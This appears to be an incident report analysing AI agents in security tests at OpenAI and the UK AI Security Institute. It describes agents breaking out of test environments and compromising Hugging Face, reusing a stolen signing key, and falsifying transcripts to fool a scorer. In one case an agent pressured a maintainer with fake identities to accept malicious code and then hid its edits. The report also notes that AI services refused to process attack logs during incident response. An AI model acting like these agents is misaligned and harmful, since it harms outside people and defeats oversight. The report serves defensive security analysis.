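Files left by earlier agents caused a further compromise. On 19 July, agents using a different model found a stolen signing key and code for using it in the package server's storage. They created a new administrator credential and regained control of the server without repeating the original break-in. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have prevented this. OpenAI had to remove the leftover files and replace the key.

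Finding every copy of a faulty model can also be hard. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using this family of models had stopped. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version that was still running.

#### How the investigators used the evidence

The companies established the connection by comparing records and did not have to rely on an agent's description of its actions. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had seen the same outside account, and the name of OpenAI's package server, in its own investigation.

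The agents' own transcripts were less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, showing a different command from the one the agent ran. The falsifications they saw were small and seemed meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. An investigator should still check important commands against the logs of the systems that received them.

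Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial services it tried first refused to process real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside service. Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. The shop could use a revocation drill to check whether its analysis tools will process a sample of realistic attack logs.

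Both companies went public before they had a complete account. Hugging Face admitted in its first announcement that it didn't know which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five weeks before its technical report. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months but suggests that a narrower one can establish the basic facts sooner.

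#### What changed, and what would have helped

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. The attack had taken place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the signs of an attack, but according to Anzenna it didn't mark the alert as urgent or page anyone on call. Hugging Face says a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

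OpenAI removed the package server from these test environments, put all their workloads in microVMs and restricted their network access. It is also extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after it knew what to look for. An earlier page might not have been enough, because the responders on 27 June had an alert, traced it to the right test and still let the test run. The pause rule addresses that failure more directly.

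| Control | Likely effect on this incident |
|---|---|
| Pausing the tests after the 27 June alert until someone had found the cause | Could have prevented the attack, which reached Hugging Face two weeks later |
| A separate, download-only package service for each test | Would have removed the message board, though a single agent might still have reached the internet |
| An urgent page at Hugging Face | Could have shortened an intrusion that lasted about 58 hours |
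| Narrow, short-lived credentials for each Hugging Face cluster | Wouldn't have stopped the first entry, but would have limited the spread |
| Automatic suspension on the 19 July alert | Too late for Hugging Face, but could have stopped agents from reading 956 of OpenAI's secrets less than three hours later |
| Remote attestation of the agents at launch | No difference, because OpenAI had started the models it meant to test |
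| Checking signatures on administrator tokens | No difference once the agents had the signing key |
| Revoking tokens one at a time | Almost none, for the same reason |

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of what the agents did once they could run code. It recommends the same remedies as for a human intruder, including least privilege and short-lived credentials.

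### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The agents in OpenAI's tests had to break through technical limits to reach Hugging Face. Later the same month, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caused trouble using access they already had. In both cases, the agents exceeded their authority without an outside attacker.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated computer networks, in which agents had to solve a security challenge. AISI did 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

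| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures don't give a reliable failure rate for either model because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents built on what it had left behind.

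In the most serious case, that agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI also can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

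The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents may have been acting outside their task for up to three days before the alert.

#### Cleaning up on someone else's service

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Each run had its own sandbox, but the messages were on GitHub, so starting a fresh sandbox did not remove them.

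AISI couldn't delete this material alone, so it worked with GitHub to remove it and to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI contacted other affected parties itself. It is also checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. The shop could similarly search for accounts, posts and shared documents that a compromised sub-agent created elsewhere, starting with the network proxy's log.

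#### Which controls would have helped

Tighter network rules would probably have reduced the harm most. The agents needed to download tools, but they didn't need to create accounts, send messages or propose changes to other people's software. A proxy that allowed only downloads from listed sites would have blocked most of these actions. Allowing all traffic to GitHub would have left them possible, because the site offers both downloads and ways to contact people. AISI used detailed network controls in its other tests and is now adding them to tests of this kind.

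Monitoring each run as it happened could have cut the delay from days to minutes. For example, an alert on the first new account would have come before the agent could use false identities to pressure anyone. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task.

Correcting the task instructions would have helped in some runs. A configuration mistake had led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, much like the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's test. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of what happened.

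A stronger sandbox would have made no difference, because no agent tried to break out. Attestation would have confirmed that AISI was running the models and settings it had chosen. Revoking AISI's credentials wouldn't have closed the false accounts, because the agents had created them on a service AISI didn't control.
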